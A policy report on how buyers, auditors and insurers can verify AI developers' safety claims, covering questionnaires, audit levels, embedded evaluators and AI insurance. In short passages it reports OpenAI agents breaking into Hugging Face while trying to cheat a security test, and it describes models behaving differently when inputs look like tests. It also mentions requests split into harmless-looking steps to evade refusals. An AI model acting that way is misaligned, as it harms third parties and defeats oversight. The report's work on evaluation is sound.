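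No sale depended on any of this, so the scores show what companies publish for the sake of their reputation and their existing customers. A customer who refused to buy without an answer might get more. In the September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the terms about particular models also covered only models more powerful than the best one the company already had. The scores stop at the end of 2024, before the release of the models that developers now sell.

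Two researchers scored the commitments separately and agreed on only 76% of the 480 judgements. They blamed ambiguous wording for much of the disagreement. A purchasing officer comparing 20 bidders' answers to a vague question would have the same problem.

### Rewriting a question so that the answer can be checked

On the FactSheet, one vendor selling a chatbot to help government staff wrote that the system "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests and from current customer feedback". The researchers gave this answer the lowest score. The claim is almost impossible to disprove, because "high" is undefined and the buyer does not know what the vendor tested or when.

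Another vendor of a similar chatbot reported that its answers were right and relevant 79.5% of the time, against a target of 90%. This is much better, but the vendor got only a middle score because it did not explain how it had run the test, and a chatbot that gets 79.5% on easy questions may be worse than one that gets 60% on hard ones.

The FactSheet's question on performance has three parts but only one answer box, so a vendor can fill the box without answering every part. A buyer could replace the question with this instruction: "Report your latest accuracy test of the version you are offering us. Fill in every line, or write 'not tested'." The answers in the table are invented.

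| Line | What the vendor must enter | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact version tested | 4.2 |
| Dataset | Its source and size, and whether the model trained on any of it | 500 questions from staff in three cities; the model trained on none of them |
| Metric | What counts as a correct answer | Two city employees agree that the answer matches written policy |
| Number | Correct answers out of the total | 410 out of 500 (82%) |
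| Date | When the test took place, and who ran it | 14 August 2026, by the vendor's staff |

The buyer now knows that the chatbot got 90 of 500 questions wrong, or almost one in five. That error rate may be acceptable for drafting internal emails, but not for telling residents whether they qualify for housing support.

The size of the dataset shows how much weight the percentage can bear. If the questions are a random sample of what staff ask, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is roughly

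1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For 410 out of 500, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. For 41 out of 50, which is also 82%, it is about 11 points, so the true figure could easily be as low as 71%. A vendor that gives only the percentage hides this difference.

The date and version let the buyer check whether the test still applies. If the vendor switched to a new underlying model in September, an August result describes a different product.

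A "not tested" option also gives honest vendors without results something to write, and separates them from vendors that are withholding results. If a vendor writes "not tested" and is later found to have had a bad result, it has made a false statement. It could have argued about the meaning of a vaguer answer such as "high accuracy".

A vendor can still choose an easy test. Buyers can prevent this by supplying the questions, and they will get more for their money if they do it together. Johnson and colleagues found that cities could not compare vendors' results because each vendor used its own data and no standard test existed for public-sector uses. If the Coalition's members agreed on one set of 500 questions for staff chatbots, each vendor would pay for one test instead of hundreds. The members would have to keep the questions private and replace them regularly so that vendors could not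 train on them.

The same approach works for a safety measure that a developer will not describe in full. A developer can easily answer yes to "Do you protect your model weights?", so a buyer could instead ask how many people were able to copy the complete weights on 1 September, how the developer counted them, and when someone outside the team last reviewed the list. The dataset is the developer's access records, and the metric is the ability to make a full copy. The answer would reveal little about how the security works, and the developer could give it in confidence if the public records law allowed. The buyer could not confirm the number on its own, but an inspector could, and the contract could treat a false number as a false statement of fact.

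Better wording may not be enough. Most of the 39 vendors ignored a direct request for a number, and researchers have yet to test whether separate lines would have led more of them to answer. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying New York City's law on AI hiring tools, which specifies the metric that bias audits must use. In the meantime, a buyer can discourage blank answers by treating a bid that contains one as incomplete and giving its reviewer the power to reject it.

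## Checking the answers: certificates, audits and the buyer's own tests

A precise answer on a questionnaire can still be false, so a buyer who relies on it needs a way to check it. A certificate is the cheapest check for the buyer because the developer has already paid for it. An audit is more thorough but needs the developer's cooperation. The buyer can also test the model at its own expense. Most of the evidence in this section concerns frontier developers, although several of the most ambitious audits began only in late 2026. The best experiment on how to pay auditors, however, took place in Indian factories.

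### Certificates

Buyers of AI often ask for one of three certificates. (SOC 2 is strictly an accountant's report, but buyers use it as a certificate.)

| Certificate | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | Who pays | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls that protect a service and its data, such as who can log in | An accounting firm that the company picks | The company | The model's behaviour, and any system outside the scope the company chose |
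| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI: policies, responsibilities, risk assessments | A certification body that the company picks | The company | Whether the risk assessments reached the right conclusions |
| FedRAMP | Security of a cloud service for US federal agencies | Usually an outside assessor, after which the government decides whether to authorise the service | The company pays the assessor | The model's behaviour, and systems outside the cloud service |

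Frontier developers can supply most of these. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer business customers a Type 2 SOC 2 report, which covers how the controls worked over several months, not just on one day. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and Google and Microsoft hold the same certificate for some of their AI services. Anthropic's was issued by Schellman, the assessor that described Microsoft's demand for this certificate. OpenAI runs some federal services under FedRAMP, and agencies have also used Claude through cloud companies that have their own authorisation. A buyer who asks a large developer for a certificate will therefore probably get one, but it won't do much to distinguish that developer from its rivals.

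A certificate of process is weak evidence of how a model behaves, because the company mostly sets its own thresholds. Suppose a developer's written procedure requires a vice-president to review the safety tests before each release. The model fails half of them, and the vice-president reads the results, decides the risk is acceptable and signs. An assessor who finds the signature will conclude that the company followed its procedure. The certificate is still somewhat useful, because a company with no procedure might have released the model without anyone reading the results.

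In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was already offering customers a yearly security audit report, but a report on staff passwords and encrypted storage could be completely accurate and still give no warning of this. Some newer standards include tests of the product itself, such as AIUC-1, which is linked to insurance.

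Buyers can learn more from a certificate by reading its scope. A developer may secure its public service well but leave the systems that store model weights more exposed, which Brundage and colleagues call a boundary mismatch. They note that at least two frontier companies have lost research secrets to theft. A buyer who cares about the weights should ask whether the assessor examined the systems that store them.

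### The four assurance levels

Audits can cover what certificates leave out, but auditors differ greatly in how much they see. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how far a reader can rely on a given audit. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI developers, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

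| Level | Length and cost | Access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides |
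| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1m or more | Partial access to the model's internals; computing records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
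| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; inspection of the hardware; surprise visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In the earlier invented example, a developer that ignored one customer's condition had an expected loss of $1m. Under the compliance rule and these estimates, the developer would pay for a first-level audit to satisfy that customer and roughly break even on a second-level one. It would want several such customers before agreeing to a third-level audit. As with an independent safety test, staff time and the risk of a bad result would add to the developer's cost.

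An accurate audit can still mislead its readers. A developer runs many models, including research versions and versions made for particular customers, and the auditor may have examined only the safest one. Small changes after the audit, such as a looser filter or a new tool, can also make the audited model more dangerous. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when other software splits the request into steps that look harmless.

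For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and to treat that conclusion as expired once any of them fails. A customer could write this into a contract by requiring a new audit letter whenever the developer changes the model or relaxes its filters.

The January 2026 proposal described METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The proposal described the second level as achievable by the middle of 2026, and the third as possible in early 2027 if large investments began soon. At the third level, someone other than the developer would have to fund the audit.

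### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it with "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Apollo Research, which also evaluates models, argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo argued that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

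Anthropic has put its promise into effect for one evaluator, METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

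Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms came days after Reuters reported a dispute in which both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture, a consulting firm, is doing its evaluation through Faculty, its AI business. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should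 evaluate a developer they do other significant business with. Accenture's managers would still have a reason to avoid an argument with Anthropic, even though the firm is large enough to survive losing it as a partner.

The METR arrangement appears closest to AAL-2 because it involves broad internal access and continues beyond a single test. It falls short of AAL-3, which would give auditors full access to every model and allow them to examine any part of the company.

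### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and published accounts of OpenAI's terms.

| Assessor | Task | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
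| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scored attempts | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings to find and fix problems in training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

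In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce said that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December. OpenAI also decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

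Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one of these conditions, which bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule keeps gossip out of the report, but an engineer's warning may reach readers only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

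In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed to two further gaps. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two assessors seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

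More time would also help. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

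On the published terms, OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and that Nightingale researchers warned Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Still, no law required OpenAI to give anyone access. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but said the access was nothing like an employee's.

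He also noticed that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is probably what a customer with a safety condition in its contract would most want to know. The customer may also be unable to enforce anything after a critical report, because the developers made these commitments to the public and not to their customers. A contract could fix that by letting the customer suspend payments if a named evaluator loses access or reports a serious breach.

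### The government's tests of Grok

A buyer that tests a model itself does not depend on the developer's choice of auditor. GSA has taken steps towards this. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that the agency had created a safety team and a method of red-teaming models, with measures of performance and harm. The team tests how well models withstand attacks and whether they produce hate speech. GSA approves related models together as "families".

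The best-known case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 Grok produced antisemitic output and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a fault that it said it had fixed. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi* reported that USAi, GSA's platform for agencies to try different models, launched with models from four companies but not xAI. GSA told FedScoop that a model's absence did not necessarily mean it had been excluded. Two sources told Wired they believed GSA had dropped an earlier deal with xAI because of Grok's output.

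GSA then signed an agreement with xAI in September 2025 that offered Grok to agencies for 42 cents each (GSA, 2025). FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* quotes an agency official as saying that GSA's safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met the agency's guidelines. Datamation reported that more than 30 advocacy groups had objected to the government's use of Grok, and that a GSA official said the agency was still running safety benchmarks and looking for the root cause of the problems.

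*Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*, a summary by the news aggregator Briefly, says that GSA kept Grok off its own platform, USAi, after the deal because internal safety tests were still under way. If so, agencies could buy the model before GSA had finished testing it for USAi.

In another case, Reuters reported that xAI lost a bid to build a Grok-based product for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A person familiar with the matter said the chatbot had not met the department's requirements. Those requirements may have concerned accuracy, security or something else, so this is weak evidence that a safety test blocked the purchase. But it suggests that a department buying a product for a particular job can be stricter than an agency adding one more model to a catalogue.

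Even when GSA acts on its test results, they cover only how a model responds to the questions the agency chose to ask. They don't show who can copy the weights or what happened during training. Taxpayers also pay for the tests, while a certificate costs the agency almost nothing.

Testing before release is not a general condition of federal sales. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. GSA's new contract clause lets the government test a model it buys but sets no minimum score. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to give GSA tools and advice for testing advanced models in real federal work. Those tests would become a safety condition if GSA set a minimum score and refused to list models that fell below it.

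### The Gujarat experiment

Developers pay for most certificates, and they at least choose their auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much such arrangements matter. The state required certain polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, at 473 plants. The researchers randomly picked 233 plants for a new auditing system and left the other 240 under the existing one. Plants in the new system could no longer choose their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random fifth of the auditors'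 measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

Auditors working under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

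Emissions at plants in the new system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest average cut relative to how widely readings vary from plant to plant. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. Because every treated plant got the whole package, the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements.

### How far Gujarat's result transfers to AI

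The auditors in Gujarat recorded false numbers, whereas complaints about AI evaluators mostly concern what the developer lets them see. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, yet OpenAI approves its staff and decides which models and documents they can use. A central fund would not change that. AI evaluation would get the same benefit only if someone other than the developer, perhaps a group of customers or a government agency, chose the evaluator and decided what it could access.

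Repeat checks are harder when experts disagree about the measure. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive because they define deception differently. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers cannot yet evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and called the evaluation of more complex systems "a mess" (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

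Even a simple score varies by chance. If the chatbot that answered 82% of 500 questions correctly were given 500 new questions of the same difficulty, its score could easily differ by nearly five percentage points, so an auditor's pay could not fairly depend on a smaller gap. Repeat checks would work much better on plain facts, such as how many people can copy the weights or whether the developer ran its tests on the version it released. An AAL-2 auditor would already do something similar by rerunning a sample of the developer's own tests.

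Random assignment requires auditors who can do one another's work, and AI has few of them. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and SecureBio's biologists would be a poor choice to inspect a company's access controls. Buyers could instead let a specialist do the audit, then randomly select which of the specialist's claims a second evaluator will check. That needs only two competent evaluators in each field, and the first would not know in advance which claims the second would examine.

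The hardest difference is that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. A factory can cheat in a similar way by running its filters only on inspection day, but a surprise visit can expose that. A second honest auditor who runs a similar test on a model may get the same reassuring result, which would make a wrong answer look more reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. Records of ordinary use inside the company can help because the model was doing real work. Apollo's pilot includes such use.

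Gujarat also had a regulator that could penalise or even close a plant, so an honest report could have serious consequences for a polluter. An honest report on an AI developer has less effect if customers keep buying anyway. But a group of customers could pay for an audit together and threaten to stop buying. Twenty companies that each paid $50,000 a year would raise $1m, about the lowest estimate for an AAL-2 audit. They could write into their next renewals that the developer must give access to the evaluator they choose, and that all twenty will stop new orders if a repeat check shows that the developer gave false information.

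## Underwriting an AI company: the cover on offer and the conditions attached

An insurer that covers a developer pays when something goes wrong, so it has a stronger reason than most customers to check what the developer says. But it can set conditions only for companies that buy its cover, and frontier developers have very little cover compared with what they could lose. Most of the evidence on insurers' conditions therefore concerns vendors and deployers.

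### How much cover frontier developers have

OpenAI has up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged with the help of the insurance broker Aon, according to people familiar with the policy who spoke to the Financial Times. Another source said the true amount was significantly lower, and all of them agreed it fell far short of the possible losses from copyright lawsuits, according to Insurance Journal's (2025) summary of that report. Insurance policies are private contracts, so it is unclear what OpenAI had to show its insurers.

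Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5bn over books it allegedly used to train its models. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not cover the full amount. Anthropic paid $300m in 2025 and still had $1.2bn of settlement liabilities on 30 June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. The highest figure for OpenAI's cover would have met only a fifth of the $1.5bn settlement. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that both companies have considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

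Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares, warns investors about the same gap. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes it as saying that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company selling shares has good reason to disclose every risk it can think of, but people in the insurance market also see this one. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

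Frontier developers have little cover mainly because insurers offer little, so their low cover is not evidence that they have refused insurers' safety conditions. Hindustan Times also reports that insurers sell small specialist policies to major AI companies, which it does not name. These policies help to reassure regulators and investors. Insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely a system is to make errors before they agree to cover it, so some frontier developers have probably let an insurer test their systems. A developer that mainly wants to reassure regulators and investors has a reason to choose an insurer with an easy test.

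### Companies with no insurer to satisfy

A large company can also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company it owns and funds. OpenAI has discussed setting one up with investors' money, according to PYMNTS. The Washington think tank CSIS says that Anthropic has reportedly explored the idea too, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some cyber and platform risks (*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*).

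A captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, enforces safety conditions poorly. Suppose a developer puts $500m into a captive, and the captive's managers ask for a $5m safety test. If the developer refuses, the managers can hardly deny it cover, because it is their owner and only customer. An outsider has influence only if the captive passes part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, which can ask its own questions.

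Self-insurance avoids moral hazard, because the developer pays for its own accidents. But the developer's liability caps still leave many losses with customers, and it cannot pay more than it owns.

A company can also have cover without any AI conditions because older policies often don't mention AI and so cover it by default, which insurers call silent cover. CSIS cites a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, which estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits from a high estimate. But the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, reached a similar view from a mid-2025 survey of 144 market participants. The survey found that, during underwriting, insurers collected little data on their customers' use of AI.

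### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Insurers have begun to end silent cover by adding exclusions. In the United States, many use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose exclusions for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third only for bodily injury and property damage from a company's products and completed work.

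By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Many of these are probably repeat filings by the same insurers in different states, because CSIS puts the number of insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026 at a little over 60. CSIS also cites a report by The Information that state regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own.

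Some exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a patient sued a clinic over a letter and wrongly alleged that a chatbot had written it, the insurer could try to refuse cover even though the clinic had used no AI.

Such an exclusion gives a company no reason to become safer. Under a full exclusion, the pharmacy in the earlier example would have no cover whether or not a pharmacist reviewed the chatbot's answers. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal". Researchers disagree about whether insurers regulate well even when they do offer cover.

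Ordinary businesses buy general liability policies, so the exclusions mostly affect deployers and smaller vendors. A deployer that loses its cover may ask its vendor for more protection, and the vendor may ask the developer, but the developer's standard terms will usually rule it out.

CSIS makes the gaps in cover look wider than they are. It uses a table, based on work by Aon, that sets 14 kinds of AI-related harm against eight kinds of insurance, and finds that 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. But many of those combinations pair a harm with a policy nobody would expect to cover it, such as patent infringement under employment insurance, and a business needs only one policy that covers each harm. Aon's work also dates from 2023, before the new exclusions, so it cannot show their effect.

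### From application to renewal

Underwriters now ask applicants for cover to provide model cards, test results, bias-testing records and descriptions of how people supervise the system, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders. Public buyers collect much the same documents, but a false answer can have worse consequences for an insurance applicant. If the policy incorporates the answers, they can become warranties, and the insurer may refuse a claim because one of them was wrong.

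Suppose a vendor writes that a person approves every refund above $500, but staff skip the check on busy days. If the system then pays out $2m in fraudulent refunds, the insurer has grounds to refuse the whole claim. A vendor that understands this will either make sure the approvals happen or give a vaguer answer, such as "staff supervise refunds". An underwriter who wants the approvals has to reject the vaguer answer.

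Some insurers then test the system and may ask the applicant to fix any problems they find. The price depends on how likely a loss is and how large it could be, and includes a margin for uncertainty. Policies are often renewed once a year, but an AI product can change much more often. Bloomberg Law notes that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A vendor that insures version 4 in January and switches to version 5 in May could therefore have no cover for a failure in June, unless it has told the insurer.

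Bloomberg Law also reports that other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. Anthropic concedes in its share filing that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior" of their models. Depending on how a court read it, this exclusion could rule out claims involving most large language models, even under a policy bought to cover one.

### AIUC-1, an insurer's own standard

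AIUC, which has backing from the Lloyd's insurance market in London, sells cover and publishes a standard called AIUC-1. The standard is for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as sending an email or making a payment. Its six areas are data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to an international body of financial regulators, shows how the controls would apply to a hypothetical agent that might issue an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. The company must provide the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the limits on its transactions and a record of the agent's actions. The company can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. An independent tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its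 role.

AIUC's assessment examines the product's behaviour, unlike the management certificates that frontier developers already hold. AIUC also prefers records of an agent's actions to the agent's own account of its reasoning, because that account may not match how it reached its decision.

For important or risky systems, AIUC recommends recording each fault, the repair, the result of a new test and the risk that remains. It wants companies to repeat their tests regularly and after a serious incident or a material change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions. A test prompted by a change can be limited to what the change affects. If a vendor adds a payment tool, for example, the tester can concentrate on payments. This keeps the cost down for vendors who update their products every few weeks.

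These recommendations are advice to regulators about banks and other financial firms, so they show what AIUC considers good practice but not how strictly it treats its own applicants. AIUC also gains from selling insurance to companies that want its certificate, which gives it a reason to keep the standard achievable. But if certified companies caused large losses, the insurers behind AIUC would have to pay and might withdraw.

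CSIS reports that AIUC offers up to $50m of cover per customer and names ElevenLabs among its policyholders. ElevenLabs trains its own AI voice models but isn't a frontier developer. Frontier developers do have connections with AIUC. One of its founders, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write its July report on agents, though that is much easier than submitting a model for certification.

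AIUC-1 may also be a poor fit for a frontier developer. AIUC argues, correctly, that testing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a finished agent is under proper control, because so much depends on the agent's tools and permissions. But an insurer who examines the finished agent has little reason to ask who can copy the model's weights or whether the developer released the model too early. A vendor could have excellent limits on the refunds its agent can issue and still use a model from a developer with weak security.

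### What other insurers examine and cover

The Geneva Association (2025), a think tank for the insurance industry, and CSIS describe several other products.

| Insurer | What it covers | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Losses when a model performs worse than an agreed level | Up to $50m |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages when a model makes errors or underperforms, and regulatory violations | Up to $25m |
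| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI against medium-sized and large deployers | Pays only on claims that arrive during the policy |
| AXA XL | Manipulated training data, missing rights to use data, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies' own generative AI, not for users of services such as ChatGPT |
| PICC (pilot in China) | Claims that generated content infringed copyright or portrait rights, or damaged a reputation | The policyholder must have been negligent or made an error |

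Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 through a product called aiSure. Its experts examine the model and set the price partly on its error rate. The insurer and the customer agree on a level of performance, and the policy pays if the model falls below it. If the policy covers the customer's own losses, it pays without anyone having to sue first.

For example, a vendor might promise that its software will misread no more than 2% of a million invoices a year. If it misreads 3%, the 10,000 extra errors cost $400,000 at $40 each. Both sides can check the number. The same method would work badly for rare and severe harms, because a model that helps one person in ten million to make a weapon could still have an excellent error rate.

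Armilla also covers underperformance, so it presumably needs a record of how the model performed at the start. Armilla arranges the policies, but insurers at Lloyd's carry the losses, so they have to trust Armilla's judgement of a model they may never have seen.

CSIS says that underwriters at Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, ask applicants, as a condition of cover, how they govern AI. Such questions are inexpensive and can reach many more companies than Munich Re's experts can, but the answers are unchecked and may be inaccurate.

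### What would count as a changed practice

Insurers and brokers say underwriting makes companies safer. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that insurance "incentivizes behavioral changes" and "validates operational discipline". Aon earns money by arranging insurance, and these remarks don't identify a company that changed its behavior.

In the consultation that AIUC answered, regulators asked for case studies of responsible AI adoption. AIUC offered none "at this time", and its refund example is hypothetical. It did ask the regulators to include a case in which a company restricted, delayed or rejected a system because the evidence was too weak. Such a case would be much more informative about underwriting than another list of controls. However, the consultation covered financial firms, so AIUC may have had examples from other industries.

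Evidence that an insurer changed an applicant's behaviour would need to include a dated test that found a fault, a repair that the insurer required, and a second test that confirmed the repair. Ideally, it would also show that the applicant had not already planned the repair. For example, an insurer could fairly claim credit if it refused to cover an agent until the vendor limited refunds to $500, and the vendor's records showed no earlier plan for a limit. If the vendor only sent a policy document that it already had, the insurer selected a careful customer but didn't change its behaviour. Selection still has some value because it can reward the careful customer with a lower price.

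### Why insurers struggle to set a price

In October 2025 the Geneva Association assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable. The criteria come from a 1982 book by the actuary Baruch Berliner and include how often losses occur, whether customers can afford the premiums and whether the law permits the cover. The summary in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) identifies the most serious problems as the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the difference between what the customer and the insurer know. The full report describes its ratings as "inherently subjective".

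Average losses are hard to estimate because insurers have few past claims, and those vary enormously in size. CSIS lists losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars over a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement. It wrongly attributes them all to AI that confidently generates false content. Anthropic's case concerned training data, and another on the list was a fraud that used faked video of a company's executives. An insurer would do better to price these risks separately. Similarly, the Geneva Association finds that older AI systems, which do one narrow task such as classifying data, are easier to insure than generative ones.

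The difference in knowledge between buyers and insurers leads to adverse selection, in which the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy cover. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 business insurance customers in six countries and found more demand among those that had suffered severe AI failures.

Suppose an insurer offers $50m of cover. A careful vendor has a 0.5% chance each year of a loss that uses all of it, and a careless vendor has a 4% chance, so their expected annual losses are $250,000 and $2m. If half the applicants are careless and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge everyone at least $1.125m a year to break even, which is four and a half times the careful vendor's expected loss. If careful vendors refuse to pay this, only the careless ones remain, and the break-even price rises to $2m.

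A reliable test would solve the problem and save the careful vendor up to $875,000 a year. That is more than the estimated cost of a first-level audit but far less than the $5m safety test in the earlier examples. So when limits on cover are low, a premium discount can pay for only the less expensive precautions. A vendor may still spend more on a precaution than the discount is worth if its customers insist on proof of insurance, as CSIS says business customers routinely do.

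Frontier models are even harder to underwrite. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers cannot properly evaluate these models when developers restrict access to them and public tests have become too easy. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, a sensible precaution that also kept underwriters from seeing what they needed. Developers could give insurers private access, and insurers could require it before offering cover.

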